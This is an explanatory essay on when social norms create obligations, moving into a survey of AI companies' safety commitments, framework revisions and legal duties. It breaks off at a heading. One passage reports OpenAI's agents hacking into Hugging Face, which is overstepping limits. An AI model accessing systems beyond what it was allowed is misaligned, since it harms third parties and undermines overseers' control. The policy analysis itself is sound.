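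Monti also answers the objection that it may be unfair to blame people for not doing something they had no reason to do. Following the philosopher Stephen Darwall, he argues that being accountable is itself a reason to act, since respecting other people involves doing what they can appropriately demand of us. Respect therefore matters in his account too, but only once the demand is appropriate, whereas Valentini uses it to explain why we should follow the norm at all.

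Monti calls the resulting obligations nonmoral because he reserves the word "moral" for obligations that rest on independent reasons for doing the act. He insists that they are no less real. Ann can blame someone who ignores the rule without an excuse, and that person has a reason to follow it. Most people who ask whether it is wrong to jump a queue would probably be satisfied with that, whether or not we call the obligation moral.

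### People who make no demands

The account seems to leave out people who have never held anyone to the norm. Monti describes a valley where noise carries loudly between the high ground and the low ground but hardly at all between houses on the same level. A convention forbids parties on the high ground at night and on the low ground by day. Susan, who lives on the low ground, complains about parties above her at night but doesn't care what her own neighbours do during the day, so she has never demanded that anyone refrain from daytime parties, as the convention requires of her.

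Monti answers that the two rules must be taken together. The value of the high residents' being accountable to Susan for quiet nights depends on her being accountable to them for quiet days, so when she enforces one rule she makes herself accountable under the other. He would probably say the same of people who have openly shown they are ready to complain but have never had occasion to. He doesn't think a convention can bind someone unless it requires something of other people that she could demand in return.

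He accepts that very young children who can't yet hold anyone accountable have no conventional obligations, and he thinks adults who scold them are mostly teaching them how the practice works. The three-year-olds who corrected Max may already be able to hold others accountable.

Whether others can hold an adult to a norm depends largely on what that adult has said and done. If the man who walks past the line for the half-empty bus has shouted at queue-jumpers himself, the other eight can hold him to the same rule. If he has never minded who boards first and never shown any readiness to complain, under Monti's mechanism the eight have no claim on him, but Valentini would say he still owes their commitment some respect.

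## Where the accounts part: false consensus, unjust norms, dissenters and defectors

The accounts mostly agree about a man who pushes into an ordinary queue at a London bus stop. The norm is fair, nearly everyone believes in it and follows it, and he has probably complained about queue-jumpers himself. The accounts start to disagree if the people in the queue only pretend to believe in queuing, if the norm is unjust, if the man never accepted it, or if half the queue has already rushed for the door.

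### When people only go along with a norm

A group can keep up a norm that few of its members believe in. In 1932 Schanck, a student of the psychologist Floyd Allport, reported on a community he called Elm Hollow. "Mrs. Salt", a leader of the influential Baptist church there, was outspoken about her conservative views, and people rarely contradicted her in public. According to Wardwell's *The Effects of the Outdoor Action Frosh Trip on Freshmen's Adaptation* (1999), church members told Schanck that other members' private views were much closer to Mrs. Salt's than their own were.

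Allport called this pluralistic ignorance. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, distinguishes it from the false consensus effect, which is people's tendency to overestimate how similar others are to them. In pluralistic ignorance, the whole group errs in the same direction, often because its most visible members are unusual. In prisons, for example, hardliners among the guards and the inmates tended to make themselves spokesmen, so everyone else thought their peers were harsher than they really were.

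Miller and Deborah Prentice published the best-known study of the subject in 1993. They asked Princeton students how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits, and how comfortable they thought the average student was. In the first survey, 132 students answered on an 11-point scale, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), and on average they rated themselves as less comfortable than their peers. The order of the questions might have caused this, and "the average student" is vague, so Prentice and Miller varied the order and also asked about friends in a second survey of 242 students. On average, students still rated themselves as less comfortable than their peers.

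They then questioned second-year students in September and again in December. Over the term the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had imagined, as *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) notes, but the women's did not. Finally, they surveyed 94 students about a new campus ban on beer kegs. Students thought others were more hostile to the ban than they were, and those who felt that their views differed from other students' were less willing to collect signatures against it.

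Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested whether telling students about pluralistic ignorance would change how much they drank. In their first week of classes, 452 new students discussed either how students misjudge one another's attitudes or how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, 143 of them reported how much they drank. Those who had discussed the misjudgment averaged 3.10 drinks a week and the others 5.05, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Students' estimates of their peers' comfort became more accurate over the year, but by about as much in both groups. Schroeder and Prentice therefore think the discussion weakened the pressure to conform rather than changing students' idea of how much drinking others would approve of.

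None of this shows that students privately rejected drinking. In September, students in the 1998 study rated their own comfort at 6.98 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11, and the average student's at 7.76. Their own average was on the comfortable side of the midpoint, and they overestimated others' comfort by less than a point. Students could also be comfortable with other people's drinking without believing that people ought to drink.

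Evidence from Saudi Arabia comes closer to a norm without acceptance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and grouped them into sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then gave the men an incentive to guess correctly how many in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters underestimated the number.

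Half of the men, chosen at random, learned the true number. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had not learned the number, 23 per cent chose the app, compared with 32 per cent of those who had. The increase came from men who had underestimated support. Three to five months later, 6 per cent of the uninformed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 16 per cent of the informed men. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

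People may give researchers the answers they think are respectable. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, which discusses how machines could learn a community's norms, warns that the fear that sustains an unpopular norm can also distort what people say about it. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this in a national survey of about 1,500 men. When asked directly, 82 per cent supported women working, and 92 per cent underestimated how many others did. Half of the sample also received a list of opinions and said only how many they agreed with, so no one had to reveal his view of any one item. By comparing responses to lists with and without the statement about women working, the researchers estimated support at 80 per cent, almost the same as when they asked directly.

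The study has two limits as evidence about acceptance. First, a man who guessed that 20 of the 30 agreed, when 26 did, underestimated support but still knew that most men shared his view. Second, a man can think both that women should be allowed to work and that a good wife stays at home.

Cristina Bicchieri defines a norm by what people expect others to do and to approve of, not by what they privately approve of. To test for a norm, a researcher has to find out what those expectations are, change them, in a story or in real life, and see whether people behave differently. If a man would keep his wife at home whatever the neighbours did or thought, he is acting on habit or conviction. The Riyadh experiment comes close to this test. It changed what the men believed about their neighbours' opinions, and some of them then chose differently, as one would expect if a norm had been holding them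 back. But a man who learns that his neighbours approve of women working may also expect more wives to work, so the experiment does not show which expectation mattered.

Whether a norm that hardly anyone accepts can create an obligation depends on where obligations come from. On Valentini's account, such a norm cannot, because people who only pretend to accept it have no commitment for others to respect. Harman's and Stahl's accounts also require real beliefs and intentions. On Monti's account, conventions exist only if most people believe they are accountable to one another. Men who criticise a neighbour because they are afraid of looking soft hold him accountable without believing that he is.

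Gilbert's account still applies when the consensus is false, because a group could be jointly committed to a rule that every member would be glad to drop. The members would be bound, though not morally, until they dared to say so. Promises also still bind, since someone who promises insincerely has still promised.

The triggering and fair-play accounts depend on what people do, so they too can apply when nobody privately accepts the norm. Suppose everyone at a bus stop secretly thinks queues are absurd but waits in turn. A man who pushes in may still make someone late, and he still benefits from the others' restraint. Simmons might say he has no fair-play duty to wait, because a man who thinks queues are absurd has not accepted their benefits in the required sense. That seems a mistake here, since the people he overtook gave up as much as they would have if they believed in queuing.

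Suppose the churchgoers of Elm Hollow avoid playing cards only because each thinks the others disapprove. A visitor deals a hand, and everyone is secretly relieved. It is hard to say whom he has wronged. If he had good reason to think the others would mind, he was careless of their feelings, but that is a fault in him rather than a breach of something he owed them. The two cases suggest that outward conformity is enough to create an obligation when people give something up to conform, or make plans based on it, and someone takes advantage of that, but not when a breach could only offend a conviction that nobody has.

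### Whether an unjust norm has any force

Suppose a village accepts a norm against eating with members of a lower caste, and Meera, who belongs to a higher one, invites a lower-caste colleague to dinner. She is surely right to do so. She might have an obligation to her neighbours to follow the norm that better reasons outweigh, or she might have no such obligation.

Someone who breaks an outweighed obligation usually still owes something to the people affected. The doctor who pushes through a queue to reach a dying man owes the people in it an explanation, if there is time. Valentini gives the example of President George W. Bush, who authorised surveillance without the legally required warrants after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even supposing that the surveillance was indispensable for preventing serious terrorist attacks, she regards the breach as wrongdoing. Even someone who thought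 Bush was right to act could think that he owed Congress an account of why he had bypassed it.

Meera may be sorry that her neighbours are upset, but she has no reason to apologise or make it up to them. This favours the view that the norm has no force, and most of the accounts support it. Valentini rules the norm out as impermissible, and on Lovett's theory it has no force because it does not help people meet any collective obligation. Lower-caste villagers could reasonably reject the norm, so Scanlon's principle does not apply, and Monti would say that there is no value in being accountable for it. Harman is the exception, since his answer depends on what else the villagers accept.

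Simmons thinks that even criminals can treat one another unfairly, so he could say that Meera has a weak obligation to the neighbours who keep to the rule. She may well have benefited from the rule, for instance if it kept lower-caste applicants away from the job she has. But if she owes anyone for that advantage, she owes the people who were kept out. Simmons's point is more plausible when the dispute is only about how wrongdoers share their burdens. If several families dig a well that lower-caste villagers may not use, and one family takes water without paying, the others can say that it cheated them, though they could not say this of a family that let everyone drink.

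On the triggering account, Meera may have an obligation to do just what the norm requires. If the neighbours would beat her guest on his way home, she ought to call off the dinner, or at least warn him and let him decide. But she owes this to her guest, and the neighbours' approval of the norm gives them no claim on her. The obligation disappears if the guest can get home safely.

Duelling is less clear, because a duel may involve only two men who both believe in the code. If adults may risk their own lives, it is hard to say that their commitment is impermissible. Valentini's answer would then probably depend on the danger, since respecting another man's commitments cannot require someone to risk being shot. A man who declined a challenge might still feel that he owed his challenger something else, such as a public apology, which could be a sign that an obligation to fight had been outweighed.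 But if he had insulted the other man, he would owe him an apology even in a country without duels.

Many norms are only partly unjust. Imagine an office where people take turns to bring in cakes and the most junior employees get twice as many turns. Plausibly, the juniors owe an ordinary share and have no obligation to take the extra turns. It would be odd if the injustice released them altogether, so that they could eat everyone's cakes and bring none, or if they had a full obligation to take the extra turns but some other reason outweighed it. This view is close to Simmons's proposal that people who get less from a scheme should bear less of its burden. It also explains why the caste norm is different, because removing the injustice from a rule against eating together leaves nothing to follow.

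If caste separation is void, the number of people who believe in it does not affect the obligation, though it may matter a good deal to anyone trying to end the practice. Miller reports the economist Timur Kuran's suggestion that pluralistic ignorance slowed the liberalisation of caste relations in India; some of the people who enforced the rule may have been waiting for someone else to break it.

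### People who never accepted the norm

In a hypothetical mountain hut with no warden, climbers accept a norm that anyone who spends the night should split an armful of logs for the next party. Oskar knows about the norm, burns the wood, splits none and says he never agreed to anything. Nadia arrives in a storm, burns the wood and leaves without having heard of the norm. Ines thinks climbers ought to carry their own fuel. She brings a stove and leaves the woodpile as she found it.

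Oskar seems clearly in the wrong. He took the benefit willingly and knowingly, which is enough to obligate him on Simmons's account, and the next party may arrive cold and wet expecting wood that he has burned. Scanlon and Valentini would also say that the norm binds him. But on Harman's account he is not a party to the agreement, and on Gilbert's he has not joined the commitment. If he has never shown any readiness to hold other climbers to the norm, Monti's mechanism does not apply to him either. Harman, Gilbert and Monti can then agree that he did wrong only by appealing to something else, such as fairness or the harm to the next party. This makes their accounts incomplete but does not refute them, since obligations connected with a norm need not all have the same source.

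Nadia's ignorance probably excuses her without cancelling what she owes. If she heard about the norm a week later, she might well feel she should split extra logs on her next visit or send the climbers a contribution towards the hut. Hart's version of fair play, which requires only that she benefited, fits this reaction better than Simmons's, which also requires her to know that others' cooperation produced the benefit. She could perhaps have guessed, though, that other people had split the logs.

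The accounts disagree most about Ines. She has taken no wood, so she has not exploited anyone's work, and the next party will find as much as she did. The fairness and triggering accounts therefore give her no duty to split logs. On Valentini's view she has one, unless her belief in carrying one's own fuel makes complying too great a burden on her. Scanlon would probably say she has one too, if the hut needs some rule about fuel and this one is fair. For Lovett, the answer depends on what the wood is for. If it keeps people alive in storms, climbers may have a collective obligation to provide it, and Ines should do her share even though she never uses any.

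Lovett's answer seems right if lives depend on the wood. If the wood only makes the evenings more pleasant, it would be kind of Ines to split some, but it is hard to believe she owes it to anyone. This counts against the idea that other people's sincere commitment to a fair rule is enough to bind someone who takes nothing from them.

Valentini's example of a visitor who takes off her shoes at a temple is better. The visitor is not doing so in return for a benefit, and keeping her shoes on might not upset anyone's plans. But the temple belongs to the worshippers, and she chose to enter. If the climbers had built the hut, owned it and posted the rule on its door, Ines would seem to have an obligation too, even though the climbers would be no more committed to the norm than before. So a dissenter may be bound partly because other people are entitled to set terms for using something and she could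 have stayed away.

One way to test this is to compare dissenters who have the same commitments but differ in how easily they can leave. A tourist who dislikes the temple's rule can view the temple from outside. A woman born in the village, who has never believed in the religion and has nowhere else to go, may have to follow its norms at every wedding and funeral. If exit matters, she has a weaker obligation to follow the norms than the tourist does, although she has lived among believers all her life. On an account that considers only whether each person has accepted the norm, their obligations are the same. Valentini can distinguish them because complying restricts the villager's agency more, and that seems partly right.

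Openly objecting to a norm makes less difference than one might expect. Oskar's announcement does not help him, because he burned the wood anyway, and Ines hardly needs to make one. An announcement matters most on Gilbert's account, because someone who says in advance that he will not join a commitment has not expressed readiness to be part of it. It may also matter if the objector hopes to change the norm. Scanlon's principle forbids only breaking the rule simply for convenience, so it does not forbid splitting no logs if one spends one's Saturdays carrying gas canisters up to the hut instead.

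### When others stop complying

By August, half the parties are leaving the hut without splitting any logs. Does a climber who has burned some wood still have to replace it?

The climbers have no rival convention to switch to, so theirs is not a coordination problem. As more of them stop leaving wood, the rest do the same work and find less wood when they arrive. In a coordination problem, such as the town with two systems of weights, the answer depends on a tipping point. Once the share of people using the other system passes that point, two-thirds in the town's case, the duty behind the convention requires people to switch.

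On the fair play account, the duty ends when defection makes the burden unfair. No one has given a formula for when that happens, but there is a natural lower limit. In the example of the ten boat owners, it is the point at which an owner who holds back ends up worse off than if nobody did. Above that limit, the climbers who still split logs benefit from one another's work and still owe one another something, but they owe nothing to the parties who have stopped. A climber could fairly leave no wood for those parties if she could split logs that only the compliers could burn, but anyone can burn logs from the woodpile. In a queue, it is sometimes possible to withhold compliance from defectors alone. Stepping in front of a man who has just pushed past you wrongs him much less, if at all, than stepping in front of someone who has waited.

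Fairness does not usually require people who follow a norm to do a defector's share as well as their own. If someone could freeze without more wood, a climber might be obliged to split a second armful, but that would be a duty to rescue people, and it would hold even if the climbers had never had a norm.

People may give up on a norm long before their obligation ends. Suppose ten parties use the hut. The first will always split logs, the second will if at least one other party does, the third if at least two others do, and so on up to the tenth, which will only if all nine others do. As long as they all comply, nobody wants to stop. If the first party gives up climbing, the tenth sees eight others complying and stops. The ninth then sees seven and stops too, and before long no one is splitting logs. If the tenth party had needed only eight others, the remaining nine would all have carried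 on.

Bicchieri's test can detect this kind of willingness, but it can't determine what people owe. The tenth party has little excuse for stopping when eight others are still keeping the woodpile full. So a norm can collapse even though most of the people who abandoned it were still obliged to follow it when they stopped. The collapse may then release everyone from that obligation, including those who had already broken it.

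For Valentini, a norm lasts as long as enough people still support it. A brief lapse does not end it, even if a whole village forgets to queue the morning after a violent attack. She does not say how many supporters a norm needs or how robust their intentions must be. If the climbers meant to split logs all summer but never did, we would begin to doubt that they intended to. Monti's conventions are more fragile because they last only if most people regularly comply.

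A promise usually remains binding when other people break theirs. If each climber had promised the hut's owner to split an armful of logs, each would still have to do it even if all the others broke their promises, unless they had promised only on condition that the others did their share. Only the owner could release them. But if two parties had promised to supply each other, one party's failure would normally free the other. A joint commitment also remains binding when some people defect, though a climber who has stopped splitting logs is in a poor position to complain about others who stop.

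One can test whether an obligation depends on what people do or on what they believe by separating the two. If the climbers all sincerely believed in the norm but had been too lazy to follow it all season, anyone who split logs now would be working for people who did nothing for her. That would be generous, but it is hard to see it as something she owes them. If instead nobody believed in the norm any more but everyone still filled the woodpile, a man who burned the wood and left none would be taking advantage of the others. So for norms that share out work, what people do seems to matter more than what they believe. For norms that express respect, belief may matter more. If worshippers ran into their temple with their shoes on to escape a flood, a visitor who arrived the next day should still take hers off.

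### The accounts compared

The table assumes that the norm passes whatever moral test each account includes.

| Account | What it adds to acceptance | Who has the claim | Does it bind dissenters? | What ends the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance is enough (Harman's version) | Nothing, but each person must share the intention | The other parties to the agreement | No | People give up the intention |
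| Triggering | A duty people already had, such as not endangering others | Those whom a breach would harm or let down | Yes, unless others can adjust without loss | Others stop relying on the norm, or coordination passes its tipping point |
| Fair play | Benefits from others' restraint, which some versions say a person must accept | Those who restrain themselves | Only if they take the benefits | Defection makes the burden unfair |
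| Fair share | A serious collective obligation that the norm helps people meet | Especially those whom a breach harms | Yes, if they share the collective obligation | The norm collapses, or its likely replacement would serve the goal better |
| Need for a shared rule (Scanlon) | An activity that needs a rule, and a rule no one could reasonably reject | Those with reason to object to a breach | Yes | People no longer generally accept the rule |
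| Value of being bound (Owens) | The good of having the obligation for its own sake | The other person in the relationship | Yes, though critics doubt that the theory supports this | Society no longer recognises the obligation |
| Promise | The person's own promise, which binds with or without a norm | The person who received the promise | No, unless they promised | Release, or the other side's breach in an exchange |
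| Joint commitment | Openly expressed readiness to be committed together; a moral obligation needs a further premise | The other parties | No, though Stahl thinks outsiders owe it respect | The parties cancel it together |
| Agency respect | Authentic, permissible commitments that are not too costly to respect | The norm's supporters | Yes, unless complying costs them too much of their own agency | Supporters give up their commitment |
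| Mutual accountability | Demands that people make of one another, and some value in being accountable | Those who can make the same demand in return | Only if they have held others to the norm or shown they are ready to | People stop following the norm or holding one another to it |

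## What AI companies have committed to, and what they have done

What these accounts imply for AI companies depends on what the companies have promised, how they worded it and how many have kept their promises. The most prominent recent commitment is a one-page accord that President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

### The September 2026 accord

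The signatories call the document a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", where "frontier" is the industry's word for its most capable models. Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so some later reports list SpaceX as the sixth company.

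The accord has four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or getting into systems in unintended ways.
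2. An internal team that checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the US government's Committee on Foreign Investment. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe each company should" implement the four layers, but say they "will" meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin says a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement at once, because nobody could show that a company had breached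 a commitment worded that way.

The wording is a little stronger than that suggests. Near the end, the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", where "this" means implementing the controls and audits. So the accord gives an opinion about what AI companies should do and also states that these six are committed to doing it, and only the second resembles a promise.

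Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding". He said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. The signatories write that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

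Martin's old committee could accept an agreement only if it was effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The external auditors might help with verification, but their task under the accord is to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if those controls worked as the company intended. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

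It will also be hard to tell what difference the accord makes, because, as Rugaber and colleagues note, the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024, so if it still has one in 2027, that will not show that OpenAI changed anything because of the accord.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in a White House statement.

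By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates are easier to check than the accord was, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But they mostly concern the start of the work, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies must announce a timeline for their technical controls by the end of the year but can choose how long it is, and the last item is only an aim.

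The pledges also remain voluntary. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor's reporter describing the accord as "nonbinding", and the reports of the meeting mention no penalty for missing a deadline.

A White House meeting in early August 2026, attended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, produced a separate voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the rules and that smaller AI companies are unhappy about that. Because the rules are unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether anyone is following them.

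### Earlier commitments and the Paris Call

The Biden administration obtained the first White House commitments in July 2023. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) lists seven companies, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple became the 16th in 2024.

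The companies made eight commitments. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it). They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society, and build systems that help with society's greatest challenges. The testing commitment applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, as many models now are.

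Martin finds the 2026 accord similar in intent to these commitments but less detailed. Its four layers omit marking AI-generated content and publishing what models can do, but they add an internal audit team and a board committee, which the 2023 commitments did not include.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20. They included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain when severe risks from a model would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

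That last commitment goes further than anything in the 2026 accord, whose signatories agreed to monitor and audit their models but did not agree to stop building them under any circumstances. But it depends on thresholds that each company sets for itself. The companies could also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

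The signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies had signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed.

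| Commitment | Signatories | Main content | Wording | Deadline | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | 7 companies, later 16 | Testing, security of model weights, marking AI content, public reporting | "Commit to" for testing, but "work toward" for sharing information | None | None stated |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds, and no development or deployment if risks stay above them | "Will" | February 2025 for the framework | None stated |
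| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | 6 companies and President Trump | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor, a board committee | "Believe each company should" and "are committed to doing this"; "will" for meetings on standards | None at first; later 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None announced |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 10 companies and 6 countries | Outside testing, shared alerts about incidents | Testing "where appropriate" | None | None reported |

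OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four. Google and Meta have signed all but the Paris Call, and Microsoft has signed all but the September accord. xAI did not sign the White House commitments of 2023.

### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

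Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. It may have had good reasons not to describe its defences. A company could also have scored well with an impressive published policy that it ignored. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

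The average also covers very different businesses. Some signatories, such as Palantir, mainly build products on other companies' models, and it is unclear what a promise to test new frontier models requires of them. The scores are better evidence of how much the public can find out than of how many promises the companies have broken.

### Who has published a safety framework

The main Seoul commitment is easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, including all six companies that later signed the September 2026 accord. The other eight were a mixed group that included IBM, Samsung and Inflection. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit and was no longer competing to build the most capable models.

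A company can have a safety framework that falls far short of good risk management. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

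Almost none of the companies put a number on how much risk they would tolerate or specified what capabilities would make them pause development. The second omission matters particularly for the Seoul commitments, because without a clear threshold, a company has no definite point at which it must stop.

A company can score low on this test without having broken its word, because the Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds, not to meet the standards of nuclear power or aviation. Stelling and colleagues also graded documents rather than practices, and a company can be more or less careful than its documents require.

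### What companies have done in particular cases

Companies have sometimes missed deadlines they set themselves. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it didn't publish its framework until August. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the following year, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never received anything close to that amount.

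Other cases involve disagreement about what a commitment means. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published a summary of its safety testing about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google said it was meeting them. The two sides agreed about the dates but disagreed about whether a company has to make its testing public when it releases a model to the public as an "experimental" version.

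In other cases, a framework seems to have made a difference. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. It therefore applied the stricter security and deployment safeguards that its policy reserved for such models. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with its ChatGPT agent.

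The record from 2026 is mixed too. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the incident caused much of the alarm that led to the September accord. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. The report came out on the day of the White House meeting, one day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

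Reports like these come from leaked emails, company announcements and journalists' sources, so they can't be used to work out how often companies follow their frameworks. Compliance seldom makes the news, and violations may also go unreported.

### Revisions and clauses about rivals

Each company writes its own framework and can revise it. The three best-known frameworks have changed several times, and each has at some point included a clause about what happens if competitors are less careful.

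OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

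Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all relevant companies adopted similar ones. It added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

Anthropic first said in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It said that if it did so, it would admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

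Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped its unilateral commitment, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place first. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also makes the policy more open by providing for regular public reports on the risks of the company's models.

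Martin explains that commercial pressure is behind such clauses, because money, staff and computing power devoted to safety can't be used to make a company's models more useful to customers. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to figures he cites from a leaked filing. He argues that the accord doesn't change these incentives, so company leaders could sincerely believe that everyone should slow down and still not slow down themselves.

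The one thing the signatories said they "will" do is meet to set standards. This could matter because competitors who agree to hold back may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had asked the government in September to let AI companies work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal officials would not object, though he finds this unclear. Amodei also published a second essay in early December. According to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it described steps Anthropic had taken unilaterally and set out five things that AI legislation needs to include.

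### Where the law holds companies to their frameworks

California has made part of this voluntary system compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also prohibits them from making materially false statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

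The act does not set a minimum level of safety for frameworks. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. California can therefore penalise a developer for ignoring its current framework, but not simply for having abandoned a stricter one.

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties. The private plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident instead allege that the company violated California's computer fraud law.

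The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce serious risks whatever they have said in their own frameworks, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to write a framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to its models.

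## What the accounts imply for AI safety commitments

Most of the commitments AI companies have made mention testing by outside evaluators. These are organisations that a developer does not own or control, and that test its models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Companies have said very different things about using outside evaluators, so whether a developer ought to use one is a good test for the accounts.

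No philosopher seems to have applied these accounts to AI companies' commitments. The nearest work is probably MacDonald's thesis *The moral significance of social conventions* (1999), which argues that professional obligations are best understood as conventions between professionals. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the accounts, and philosophers who hold these accounts might draw different ones.

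### Four companies

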